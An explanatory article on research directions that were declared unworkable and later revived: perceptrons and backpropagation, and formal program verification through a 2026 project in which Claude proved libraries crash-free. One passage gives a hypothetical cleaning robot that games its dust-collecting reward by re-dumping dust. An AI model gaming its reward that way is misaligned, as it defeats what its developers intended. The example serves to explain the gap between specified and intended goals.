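# AI alignment research directions declared unworkable and later revived

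## What it means to declare a research direction unworkable

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Respected researchers once wrote off several of the methods it now uses or is trying again. One is formal verification, which means proving by strict logic that a program meets its written requirements. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) called it "bound to fail" in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries.

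A futility claim is a public argument that a research direction cannot succeed, would take too many resources, or would not help if it succeeded. People act on such claims. One reader of the 1979 paper, a manager in business computing, wrote to the journal that the paper was of practical value to him because it explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs (Pomerantz, *Letter to the Editor*). If enough funders, supervisors and students come to the same view, a direction can lose a generation of work. A revival is the return of sustained work after a futility claim had drawn effort away, whether or not the revived work succeeds.

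### Networks, training and proofs

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network consists of many small units, its neurons, each of which computes a single number from its inputs and passes it on. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a simple fixed rule f, such as replacing negative values with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

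Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Neurons usually sit in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A large language model, a network that has learned to continue text, can have many billions of weights.

Training sets these weights, starting from random values. It repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The mathematician and AI pioneer Seymour Papert describes a very small case in *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988). A network received two inputs, each a one or a zero, and had to answer whether they differed. There are only four possible pairs, and a programmer could write the rule in one line, but the network needed 2,232 rounds of training. In each round, it received one pair and then a signal for right or wrong. The trained weights are numbers without labels,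 so even the people who trained a network may not know how it reaches its answers.

Often there is no right answer to compare a system's output with, only a score. A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes, so it determines what training pushes the system towards. It is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) but hard to write for most of what people want. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up would score highest by emptying its bag on the floor and picking up the same dust again. Much alignment work concerns this gap between the reward function people write and what they intended.

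Formal proofs have a similar gap. A formal proof spells out every step according to explicit rules, so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that mathematicians skip obvious steps when writing for each other, but a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) needs all of them. For software, the proof establishes that a program meets its specification, the requirement as precisely written. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a correct proof could show that a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

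### Four kinds of futility claim

It helps to put the decision crudely. Work on a direction is worthwhile if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the work succeeds, V is the value of success, and C is the cost, including whatever else the same people could have done. A theorem is an argument that p is zero. A run of failed experiments is an argument that p is small. A cost argument concerns C, and the verdict that success would not help puts V near zero. The boundaries are somewhat fuzzy, but the division is useful because different things overturn each kind of claim.

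An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method meets a stated goal under stated assumptions. For example, the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning show that if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on average, so none is best in general. The proofs are correct, but that assumption doesn't hold for the problems people care about, and some algorithms are far more useful than others on those problems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems of this sort and finds that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Several entries in its table have no proof, and the entry on the uncontrollability of AI carries the note "under degenerate conditions".

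People can also keep the assumptions and change the goal. Arrow's theorem, from the study of voting, shows that no method can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking and also meet a short list of reasonable conditions. According to *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), this result led to a lot of new work on collective choice because it showed researchers which conditions they could vary.

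Failed experiments are weaker grounds for declaring a direction unworkable. Suppose researchers examine the neurons in a language model, find that most respond to several unrelated things, and conclude that nobody will understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time. Their measurements may be correct, but a better tool than those available at the time could still overturn the conclusion. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues more generally that long effort without progress shows only that success has not been possible yet, perhaps because some piece of theory or data is still missing.

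Partial success is also hard to recognise in AI. Papert observes that a short hop on a beach in the early days of aviation was still a flight, whereas a little intelligence looks like stupidity. Readers could see the network that took 2,232 rounds to learn a trivial rule as either a failure or an early success, depending largely on what they already believed.

Arguments that a direction is too expensive are perhaps the most likely to go out of date unnoticed, because prices can change without affecting the direction's reputation. In May 2026, five months before Anthropic's announcement, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as expensive enough that production software rarely used it. Some resource requirements cannot fall this way. Hossenfelder cites a calculation that a detector the size of Jupiter, running for the lifetime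 of the universe, could not measure a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, and that any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. That limit is closer to a theorem than to a price. Physicists who still hope to test quantum gravity have challenged the argument's assumptions, which seems the sensible response.

Someone may also accept that the work is feasible and affordable but deny that it would do any good. On this view, even a complete account of every neuron in a network would not make its users safer. More evidence of feasibility does not answer this objection, but changing the goal can, as can a change in the world that makes the original goal matter more. Formal verification has benefited somewhat from a change of the second kind. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) writes that it was long seen as useful in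 niche cases at best, and attributes the new interest mainly to AI coding. A proof of correctness is more useful when AI agents write programs that no person fully understands than when a colleague wrote the code and can explain it.

Claims that a research direction is futile often combine these kinds of argument. De Millo and colleagues used all four within ten pages: mathematical lower bounds on the length of formal proofs, the absence of even one verified working system, the limits of time and energy, and doubt that a programmer could learn from the message "VERIFIED" whether the program was safe. Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others. Even if proofs became easy to produce, for instance, the specification could still be wrong.

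Hossenfelder is more hopeful than the inequality justifies. She argues that there is always reason to hope because nobody can ever establish a fundamental impossibility, since every proof depends on assumptions about the world that might be false. Her argument is fair, but it shows only that p might be above zero, which is also true of a great many bad ideas.

### Four questions for each case

To see what went wrong in a dismissal, if anything did, it is necessary to separate the critics' argument from what others made of it. Four questions do most of the work:

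1. What exactly did the critics claim?
2. What evidence supported the claim?
3. What did people infer beyond that evidence?
4. What changed afterwards?

The answers can differ widely, as shown by an episode from physics that the philosopher of science Radin Dardashti recounts in detail in *No-Go Theorems* (2021). In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries concern space and time. For example, the laws of physics are the same in every place and at every time. Internal symmetries concern exchanges between kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons, which respond alike to the strong nuclear force. Physicists hoped that a merger would explain, among other things, why the proton and the neutron differ slightly in mass.

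In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five listed conditions, spacetime symmetries and internal symmetries cannot mix. Physicists drew the broader conclusion that the project of mixing them was over. They knew of problems with some of the five conditions, but they did not respond to the theorem by trying to weaken those conditions, and most of the discussion stopped.

Between 1971 and 1974 three separate groups mixed the two sorts of symmetry after all. None had set out to do so, and none mentioned the theorem in their first papers. Besides the five assumptions, Coleman and Mandula had taken it for granted that symmetries combine by the rules of an ordinary Lie algebra, the standard mathematics of continuous symmetry. The new theories, which physicists call supersymmetry, dropped this assumption and used a wider kind of algebra. This did not show that nature is supersymmetric.

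People can disagree for decades about exactly what a critic claimed. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no "hidden variables", meaning deeper quantities that quantum theory leaves out, could complete quantum mechanics. Three years later Grete Hermann objected that he had assumed what he set out to prove. In 1963 two physicists who did not know of her objection still described the proof as a "rather decisive answer". John Bell argued in 1966 that the formal proof did not justify the informal conclusion, and in 2010 Jeff Bub argued that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim. Dardashti takes this as a sign of how hard such results are to interpret. It also suggests that people can go on relying on a futility claim for thirty years after a serious objection because they have never come across the objection.

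### Selection and retelling

Cases chosen because they were revived cannot by themselves show how often dismissals are wrong. For example, one field might dismiss 100 research directions and be wrong about 10, while another dismisses only 10 and is wrong about all of them. If half of the mistaken dismissals in each field eventually lead to a revival, both fields will have five revivals, even though their error rates are 10% and 100%.

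Counting the directions that were never revived would only partly help to estimate how often such dismissals are mistaken. Some directions stayed abandoned because the idea was bad, but others may have done so because nobody tried again. As Hossenfelder remarks, a mistaken belief that progress is impossible can be enough to prevent it. A revival does not always mean the dismissal was mistaken, either, since the revived work may fail again. These cases can still show how a dismissal goes wrong when it does.

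Later retellings often make a dismissal harsher than it was. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book about the abilities and limits of a simple early kind of neural network. Papert complained that people read it as proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He added that more than half of the book concerned surprising things that such networks can do. As a co-author he was hardly a neutral witness, and he conceded that there was some hostility behind the research and that the book misled readers by treating the simple networks as the heart of the subject.

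In a sociological study of the controversy, Mikel Olazaran links the misreading to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach. He argues that the proofs came to be treated as an official verdict against neural networks as symbolic AI established itself and its claim on resources, and that the official history changed again after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Accounts of the dismissal may therefore be distorted in either direction. A harsh dismissal makes the revival look more heroic, while critics whose predictions have held up poorly have some reason to remember themselves as moderate.

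The 1979 attack on verification by De Millo and colleagues can be presented as a declaration that the direction was unworkable or as a more limited objection, but quoting only the passages that support one reading misrepresents the paper. They wrote that verification was bound to fail. Near the end, they also wrote that they could only argue against it, "not blast it off the face of the earth", and asked their colleagues not to let it become the only avenue.

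## Neural networks after Minsky and Papert, 1958–2012

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* contained theorems about one kind of neural network and a guess about another. Many later readers did not distinguish the theorems from the guess.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his design for the perceptron in 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first machine Rosenblatt's team built, the Mark 1. It had 400 input units in a 20 × 20 square, known as the retina. These fed 512 association units, each receiving connections from at most 40 inputs, and the association units fed eight output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units. People now call this a single-layer network because it has one layer of adjustable weights.

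An output unit gives the answer 1 if its weighted sum is above zero, and 0 otherwise. When the answer is wrong, the learning rule changes each weight by

change in wᵢ = r × (correct answer − actual answer) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the signal from association unit i and r is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. If the unit answered 0 and should have answered 1, the bracket equals 1, so the weights on all active signals go up and the sum will be higher next time. If it answered 1 and should have answered 0, those weights go down. Rosenblatt argued that this procedure always succeeds after a finite number of corrections, provided that some set of weights gives the right answer to every example. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, a later proof by Novikoff in 1962 tightened the result. Minsky recalled that he had not believed the claim at first. When it turned out to be correct,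 he began to worry about what such a machine could not do.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the project, presented it to the press in July 1958. A perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 computer correctly identified whether a square lay on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence". Olazaran explains that the perceptron grouped shapes by how much they overlapped on the retina. It could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if they had appeared in random places. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train earlier layers of connections and how to tell a figure from its background.

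### Why a single unit cannot compute XOR

The simplest task that defeats a single unit is exclusive or (XOR), which Papert's example network took 2,232 rounds to learn. The answer should be 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose one unit receives both inputs directly and answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. To get all four cases right, its weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

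- Inputs 0 and 0, answer 0: b ≤ 0
- Inputs 1 and 0, answer 1: w₁ + b > 0
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer 1: w₂ + b > 0
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no suitable weights exist.

Adding one hidden unit, h, between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, which happens only if both inputs are 1. The output unit receives both inputs and h, with a weight of −2 on h, and outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 > 0.

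| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with XOR and noted that networks with intermediate layers could compute any logical function. But he wrote that nobody had found general criteria for training those layers.

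### The theorems and the conjecture

Minsky and Papert's theorems were a good deal stronger than the XOR example to which popular accounts often reduce their book. Minsky and Papert allowed association units between the retina and the output, and let each unit compute any function of its inputs, but they restricted the number of inputs each unit could receive. They called the largest such number the order of the perceptron. Without a restriction of this kind, a single association unit could take the whole retina as input and do the entire task, which would defeat the purpose of combining many small local computations.

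Their first important example was parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. With two inputs, this is XOR. They proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit connected to every input on the retina. On the Mark 1, that would have meant a unit with 400 connections instead of 40.

The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on m, the number of active inputs, and not on which ones are active. If some set of weights computes parity, we can average the output unit's sum over every rearrangement of the inputs, and the average will still be above zero when m is odd and not above zero when m is even. If no association unit sees more than k inputs, this average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. But as m runs from 0 to n, the size of the retina, the polynomial must switch between these two conditions n times, which requires a degree of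 at least n. Therefore k must be at least n.

The other example was connectedness, the task of deciding whether all the active points form a single piece. The required order also grows without limit as the retina grows. For a retina of 100 × 100 points, Minsky and Papert calculated that some units would need to take input from many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert had a simpler argument for perceptrons in which each association unit sees only a small patch. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at the left end joins the pieces, as does a certain change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. No patch covers both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the output unit's sum. To distinguish the connected figures from the disconnected ones, that sum would have to satisfy the same four inequalities as in the XOR problem, with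 the two ends as inputs.

An ordinary program can do either task easily. To test connectedness, for example, it can mark one black square, then the black squares that touch it, then their black neighbours and so on, and finally check whether any black square is still unmarked. Minsky and Papert used this comparison to argue for symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. His reply is fair if the aim is to model human perception, but it would not have helped anyone who wanted a useful machine.

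Minsky and Papert's proofs concerned what a single-layer perceptron can represent. According to the notes *reading perceptron book*, chapters 0 to 10 cover representation and only chapters 11 and 12 deal with learning. They had no theorem about networks with several adjustable layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension would prove "sterile". But they thought the question deserved research, and they allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. They had therefore proved that a narrow class of machines could not succeed, but had only an opinion about the much wider class that Rosenblatt's side cared about. Block objected that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure".

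### Who left the field, and when

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and followed three American projects. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a successful learning rule for one layer and spent years looking for a rule for two. Widrow told him that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". In about 1965 or 1966 the group moved to adaptive antennas, which used the same single-layer rule to cancel interference. Engineers later built that rule into modems and telephone echo cancellers.

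Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money and ideas for its network machine, Minos, at around the same time. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then built Shakey, a mobile robot that reasoned with symbols.

Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971, but he had never found the money for the large machine he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who handled research funding at ONR, remembered that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the decade from 1964 and concentrated it on a few centres of symbolic AI. Rosenblatt may not have been as short of money as this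 makes him seem, since a colleague at his memorial recalled grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, apparently for all his projects together. Denicoff also doubted that more money would necessarily have brought more progress.

Olazaran counts both the rise of symbolic AI and the digital computer among the causes of the official verdict against neural networks. Digital computers worked one step at a time, which suited symbolic programs better than networks whose units all work at once. The verdict then helped supporters of symbolic AI argue their case. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own.

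The official history is still repeated, sometimes in exaggerated form. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* describe the theorems as correct but attribute the near-complete abandonment of neural network research for over a decade to the way people interpreted them. An essay published by Triple Ampersand (2020) mentions a version in which the book led to fifteen years without any AI research. That cannot be right, because symbolic AI research continued throughout.

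According to a rival account, the book mattered much less than either version suggests. The campaign against perceptrons was well under way by about 1965, and Widrow and the SRI group had left neural network research at least two years before the book appeared. Minsky had raised the connectedness problem in print in 1961. In 1963 the editors of the leading collection of AI papers called progress on neural approaches "barely discernible" and left them out. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get more funding well before 1969.

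Olazaran's chronology fits this account fairly well, and he describes the book as a last push. His evidence is also more compatible with technical causes than his theory is. He holds as a matter of method that the winning side's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so cannot explain why the controversy ended. But Widrow and the SRI researchers told him that they gave up largely because they could not train a second layer, a problem they knew about independently of Minsky and Papert.

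Minsky and Papert described the effect of their book differently at different times. In 1981, with neural networks still out of favour, Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when networks were back in fashion, Papert cast them as Snow White, and himself and Minsky as the huntsman who was sent to kill her and brought back a pig's heart as proof. He blamed the culture of AI, which looked for one universal mechanism of intelligence and so took a precise account of one machine's limits as a general condemnation. This explanation has some merit, but he and Minsky had themselves used the word "sterile".

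### How backpropagation trains hidden units

Rosenblatt's learning rule needs the correct answer for each unit whose weights it adjusts. The training examples supply this for the output units but not for the hidden ones. When the network gives a wrong answer, the rule therefore provides no way to tell which hidden units were at fault, or whether their outputs were too high or too low. Rosenblatt had suggested in 1962 that errors could travel backwards from the outputs, and used the term "back-propagating", but he had no reliable way to do it.

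David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published one in 1986. They first changed the units. In the older machines, a unit jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect and gave no hint about which way to go. They replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the result. Training then repeats four steps:

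1. Run an example through the network and record the output of every unit.
2. For each output unit, calculate an error signal, (t − o) × o(1 − o), where t is the correct answer and o is the actual one. The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the curve, which measures how much the unit would respond to a small push.
3. For each hidden unit, take the error signals of the units it feeds, multiply each by the connecting weight and add them up. Multiply the total by the hidden unit's own slope.
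4. Change each weight by r × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (output of the sending unit).

For example, suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the correct answer is 1. Its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 connects to it with a weight of 2, so the hidden unit's error signal is 2 × 0.096 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.048. This signal is used because there is no correct answer to compare the hidden unit's output with. It is positive, so the weights on the hidden unit's active inputs should rise slightly.

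One backward pass computes which way to adjust every weight, and takes about as much work as running the network forwards. Testing each weight separately would take a million runs for a network with a million weights.

Backpropagation solved the training problem in practice, but not in the form Minsky and Papert had posed it. They had asked for a convergence theorem like Rosenblatt's, and researchers instead accepted a method that usually worked. Backpropagation only moves towards a smaller error, so it can stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere.

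### How much the dismissal delayed

Backpropagation predated 1986. Control engineers had used closely related methods by the 1960s, and Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed a version in the early 1970s. Werbos told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky called it unpromising. Werbos's thesis committee was also doubtful, and he ended up applying the method to political forecasting. He was recalling the conversation with Minsky almost twenty years later, so his account deserves some caution, but Minsky brought up Werbos's idea himself when Olazaran interviewed him. Minsky said it was trivial, learned slowly, usually got stuck at local minima and was perhaps too demanding for the computers of 1970.

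Papert rejected the excuse that earlier computers had been too slow. He wrote that the demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Rough arithmetic supports him. If each of the 2,232 rounds in the XOR experiment took a hundred operations, the total was about 220,000. A fast computer of 1970, at perhaps ten million operations a second, would have finished in a small fraction of a second.

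The network that ended the argument in 2012, by contrast, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 1970 computer would have needed about 1,600 years to perform them. There were also no large collections of digital photographs in 1970 to train the network on.

The dismissal may have delayed the development of backpropagation by as much as fifteen years, from Werbos's meeting with Minsky to 1986. It probably delayed the applications that made neural networks dominant by much less, since these had to wait for hardware and data anyway. Fifteen years is an upper estimate because Widrow's group had looked for a training method with money and enthusiasm and failed to find one. On the other hand, a larger field in the 1970s would have had more people to notice Werbos's work, and small networks can be useful. In the 1990s, networks trained by backpropagation were reading handwritten amounts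 on bank cheques, on computers that were slow by later standards.

### The second period of doubt

In 1988 Papert warned that the revival might rest "on quicksand", because all its results came from toy-sized problems and nobody had shown that performance would hold up in larger networks. He expected the networks to scale very badly. The earlier claim had been that nobody could train networks with several layers, but Papert was now arguing that training them would not lead to anything big.

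Experience in the 1990s seemed to support his view. Backpropagation worked well with one or two hidden layers but poorly with many. One reason is that, in the third step of the method, each layer on the way back multiplies the error signal by a slope of the form o(1 − o), which is never more than a quarter. Over ten layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. Many researchers also worried, as Minsky had, about local minima.

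Support vector machines, a rival to neural networks that Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in their modern form in 1995, separate two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. Their training problem has no false local minima, so two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. On the modest datasets of the time, they often did as well as neural networks or better, with less tuning. It was reasonable to prefer them, but the prejudice against neural networks went further than the evidence. Patrice Simard, David Steinkraus and John Platt recalled in 2003 that the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine learning conference, had noticed in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

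A few groups kept working on neural networks. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that they could train deep networks by first training one layer at a time and then training the whole network, which brought some people back. The decisive result came in 2012, in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network with eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used other methods.

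The main change was scale. Krizhevsky trained the network in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, still using the backpropagation method that Hinton had helped to publish in 1986 to calculate the weight changes. The team also replaced the S-shaped curve with a simpler rule that passes positive sums on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for any positive sum, so error signals fade less quickly as they pass back through the network. Local minima also turned out to matter less than people had feared. In a 2015 review, Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote that poor ones are rarely a problem in large networks.

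## Proving programs correct, 1977–2026

Neural network research revived once computing power became cheap enough, but program verification was held back by a shortage of labour. In the 1970s an expert could spend weeks proving a one-page program correct, and critics argued that proofs about larger programs would be worthless even if somebody wrote them.

### A proof of a small program

Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out the standard method for proving programs correct in the late 1960s. The program below uses repeated subtraction to divide one whole number, a, by another, b. It should leave the quotient in q and the remainder in r.

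```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

The specification's precondition, a ≥ 0 and b > 0, must be true before the program starts. Its postcondition, a = q × b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, must be true when the program stops. Running the program on 17 and 5 correctly gives q = 3 and r = 2, but this checks only one pair of numbers.

A proof covers every pair at once. The main step is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true each time the program reaches the top of the loop. In this case it is that a = q × b + r and r ≥ 0. The proof then has four steps:

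1. At the start, q = 0 and r = a, so the equation becomes a = 0 × b + a. The precondition ensures that r ≥ 0.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and the loop runs once more, which happens only if r ≥ b. The new values satisfy (q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + r = a, and r − b is still at least 0. The invariant therefore remains true.
3. The loop stops only when r < b. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.
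4. Each round lowers r by at least 1, and r never falls below 0, so the loop must stop eventually.

If b were 0, the fourth step would fail and the program would run forever. Without r < b, the postcondition would be too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list could meet.

Modern tools automate much of the algebra, but people usually have to supply the ideas for the proof. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users of the verification language Dafny often still have to write loop invariants and explain why the program terminates, and most software developers have never learned the logic this requires.

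### The case against verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis presented their argument at a conference in January 1977 and published the better-known version two years later. They held that a proof alone provides little confidence in a theorem, and that confidence comes from a social process in which a mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, referees examine it, and other people restate, generalise and use it. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once reached contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the mistake in either.

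"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that program proofs could never go through the social process by which mathematicians check each other's proofs. It gave the hypothetical example of a programmer who receives a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. No colleague would want to hear about it, and "Nobody is ever going to read it", so people could only accept the proof on blind faith or ignore it.

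De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic program verifiers were "out of the question" and cited results on the length of formal proofs. For one simple class of formulas, a computer that could decide every case up to a thousand bits long would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. They added that a working verifier would always print "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program contains mistakes.

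They also doubted that anyone could write the specifications. A textbook algorithm can be specified in a line or two, but the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Real specifications are often about as large as the systems they describe, and they change constantly. Programmers also revise the program and the specification to fit each other, so agreement between the two is no longer an independent check. Every specification also starts from someone's informal idea of what they want, which no formal proof can cover.

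Supporters of verification hoped to start by proving small algorithms correct and then combine those proofs into larger ones. De Millo and colleagues replied that verifying small algorithms does not scale up to verifying large systems, just as looking after a sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten. By one estimate, more than half of the code in a production system dealt with user interfaces and error messages. Changing a single line could wreck the whole system, so they saw no reason to expect a proof of one version to help verify the next. They made no exception for air-traffic control or missile systems, because higher stakes did not make verification any more possible.

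In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer added a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. The division proof above, for example, is about an ideal machine that always subtracts correctly, and only observation can show whether a particular chip does. Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field.

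Fetzer was right, but his argument applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, and engineers still find those useful. In practice, the part between the model and the machine is often more software. The blog kirancodes describes a program for the zlib compression format with a proof, in the proof assistant Lean, that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. An AI agent then ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. The proof relied on the runtime being correct, but the runtime could be verified too.

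### The replies

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra responded to the conference version with contempt in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages* (1977). He called the paper's opening claim "obviously wrong", because everyone knew of cases in which a proof had greatly increased confidence in a program. He also objected that researchers did exchange and discuss such proofs. To the point that some theorems have impossibly long proofs, he replied that many simple statements have no proof at all, that nobody minds, and that a mathematician's job is to find the theorems that do have short proofs.

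Dijkstra had a good answer to the length theorems. The theorems concern the worst cases in a class of formulas, and a program written to be useful is unlikely to be among them. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, add that a proof checker accepts intermediate results, as mathematicians do, so nobody has to write out the full deduction from first principles.

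Large formal proofs of programs have turned out to be long and unattractive, much as the critics expected. Dijkstra had expected formal proofs to be concise and elegant, and he dismissed as a caricature the critics' suggestion that one line of program needs 66 lines of proof.

Leslie Lamport, another leading computer scientist, later wrote that the 1979 paper contained excellent observations but had drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineering without verification to an unrealistic idea of verification held only by "its most naive proponents", although he admitted that there were quite a few of them. The journal printed his 1979 letter as a rebuttal, but he had meant it as a complaint about the publisher's rules for submitting algorithms, which appeared in the same issue as the paper. The rules covered even the comments in the code but did not require any argument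 that the algorithm worked.

The reply that has held up best came from W. D. Maurer, also in 1979. As Asperti and colleagues recount, he compared verifiers to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. People had once done this translation by hand, but by 1979 compilers did it and programmers trusted the results without reading them. Maurer hoped people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. He also accepted that correctness has an informal part, which is whether the specification matches what users expect, and said that the formal and informal parts are worthless without each other.

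### CompCert and seL4

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues pointed out that nobody had verified a working system, but by 2009 there were two well-known examples.

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires. The work took around three person-years and roughly 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), about three quarters of them proof. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs across the compilers, but the ones in CompCert lay outside the parts the proof covered. Gernot Heiser, one of the scientists behind seL4, wrote on his blog microkerneldude in 2021 that CompCert still had an unverified front end and was much worse than the standard compiler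 GCC at optimising systems code.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. The proof shows that the C code does what a detailed specification requires. Testing had found 16 defects before the verification began, and the verification found another 144. The team at first assumed that the compiler was correct. Later work extended the guarantee to the machine code, and by 2021 this included a version for RISC-V, an open design for processors.

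These projects refuted the claim that nobody could verify a system capable of real work, but they weakened the argument about cost much less. The seL4 figures come to 435 lines of C per person-year, or about two lines per working day. At that rate, the Linux kernel of 2009, with more than ten million lines, would have needed over 20,000 person-years. A company in 2010 could reasonably ignore verification for almost all of its software.

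### Proofs for 123 libraries

The project that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published in October 2026 began with existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can only sample the possible inputs, since there are more than a trillion that are just five bytes long.

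Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. A memory-safety error is the use of memory outside the area set aside for the purpose, a common source of security holes. An assertion is a check that programmers have written into the code. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, the small part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid, checked them. The project took a few weeks.

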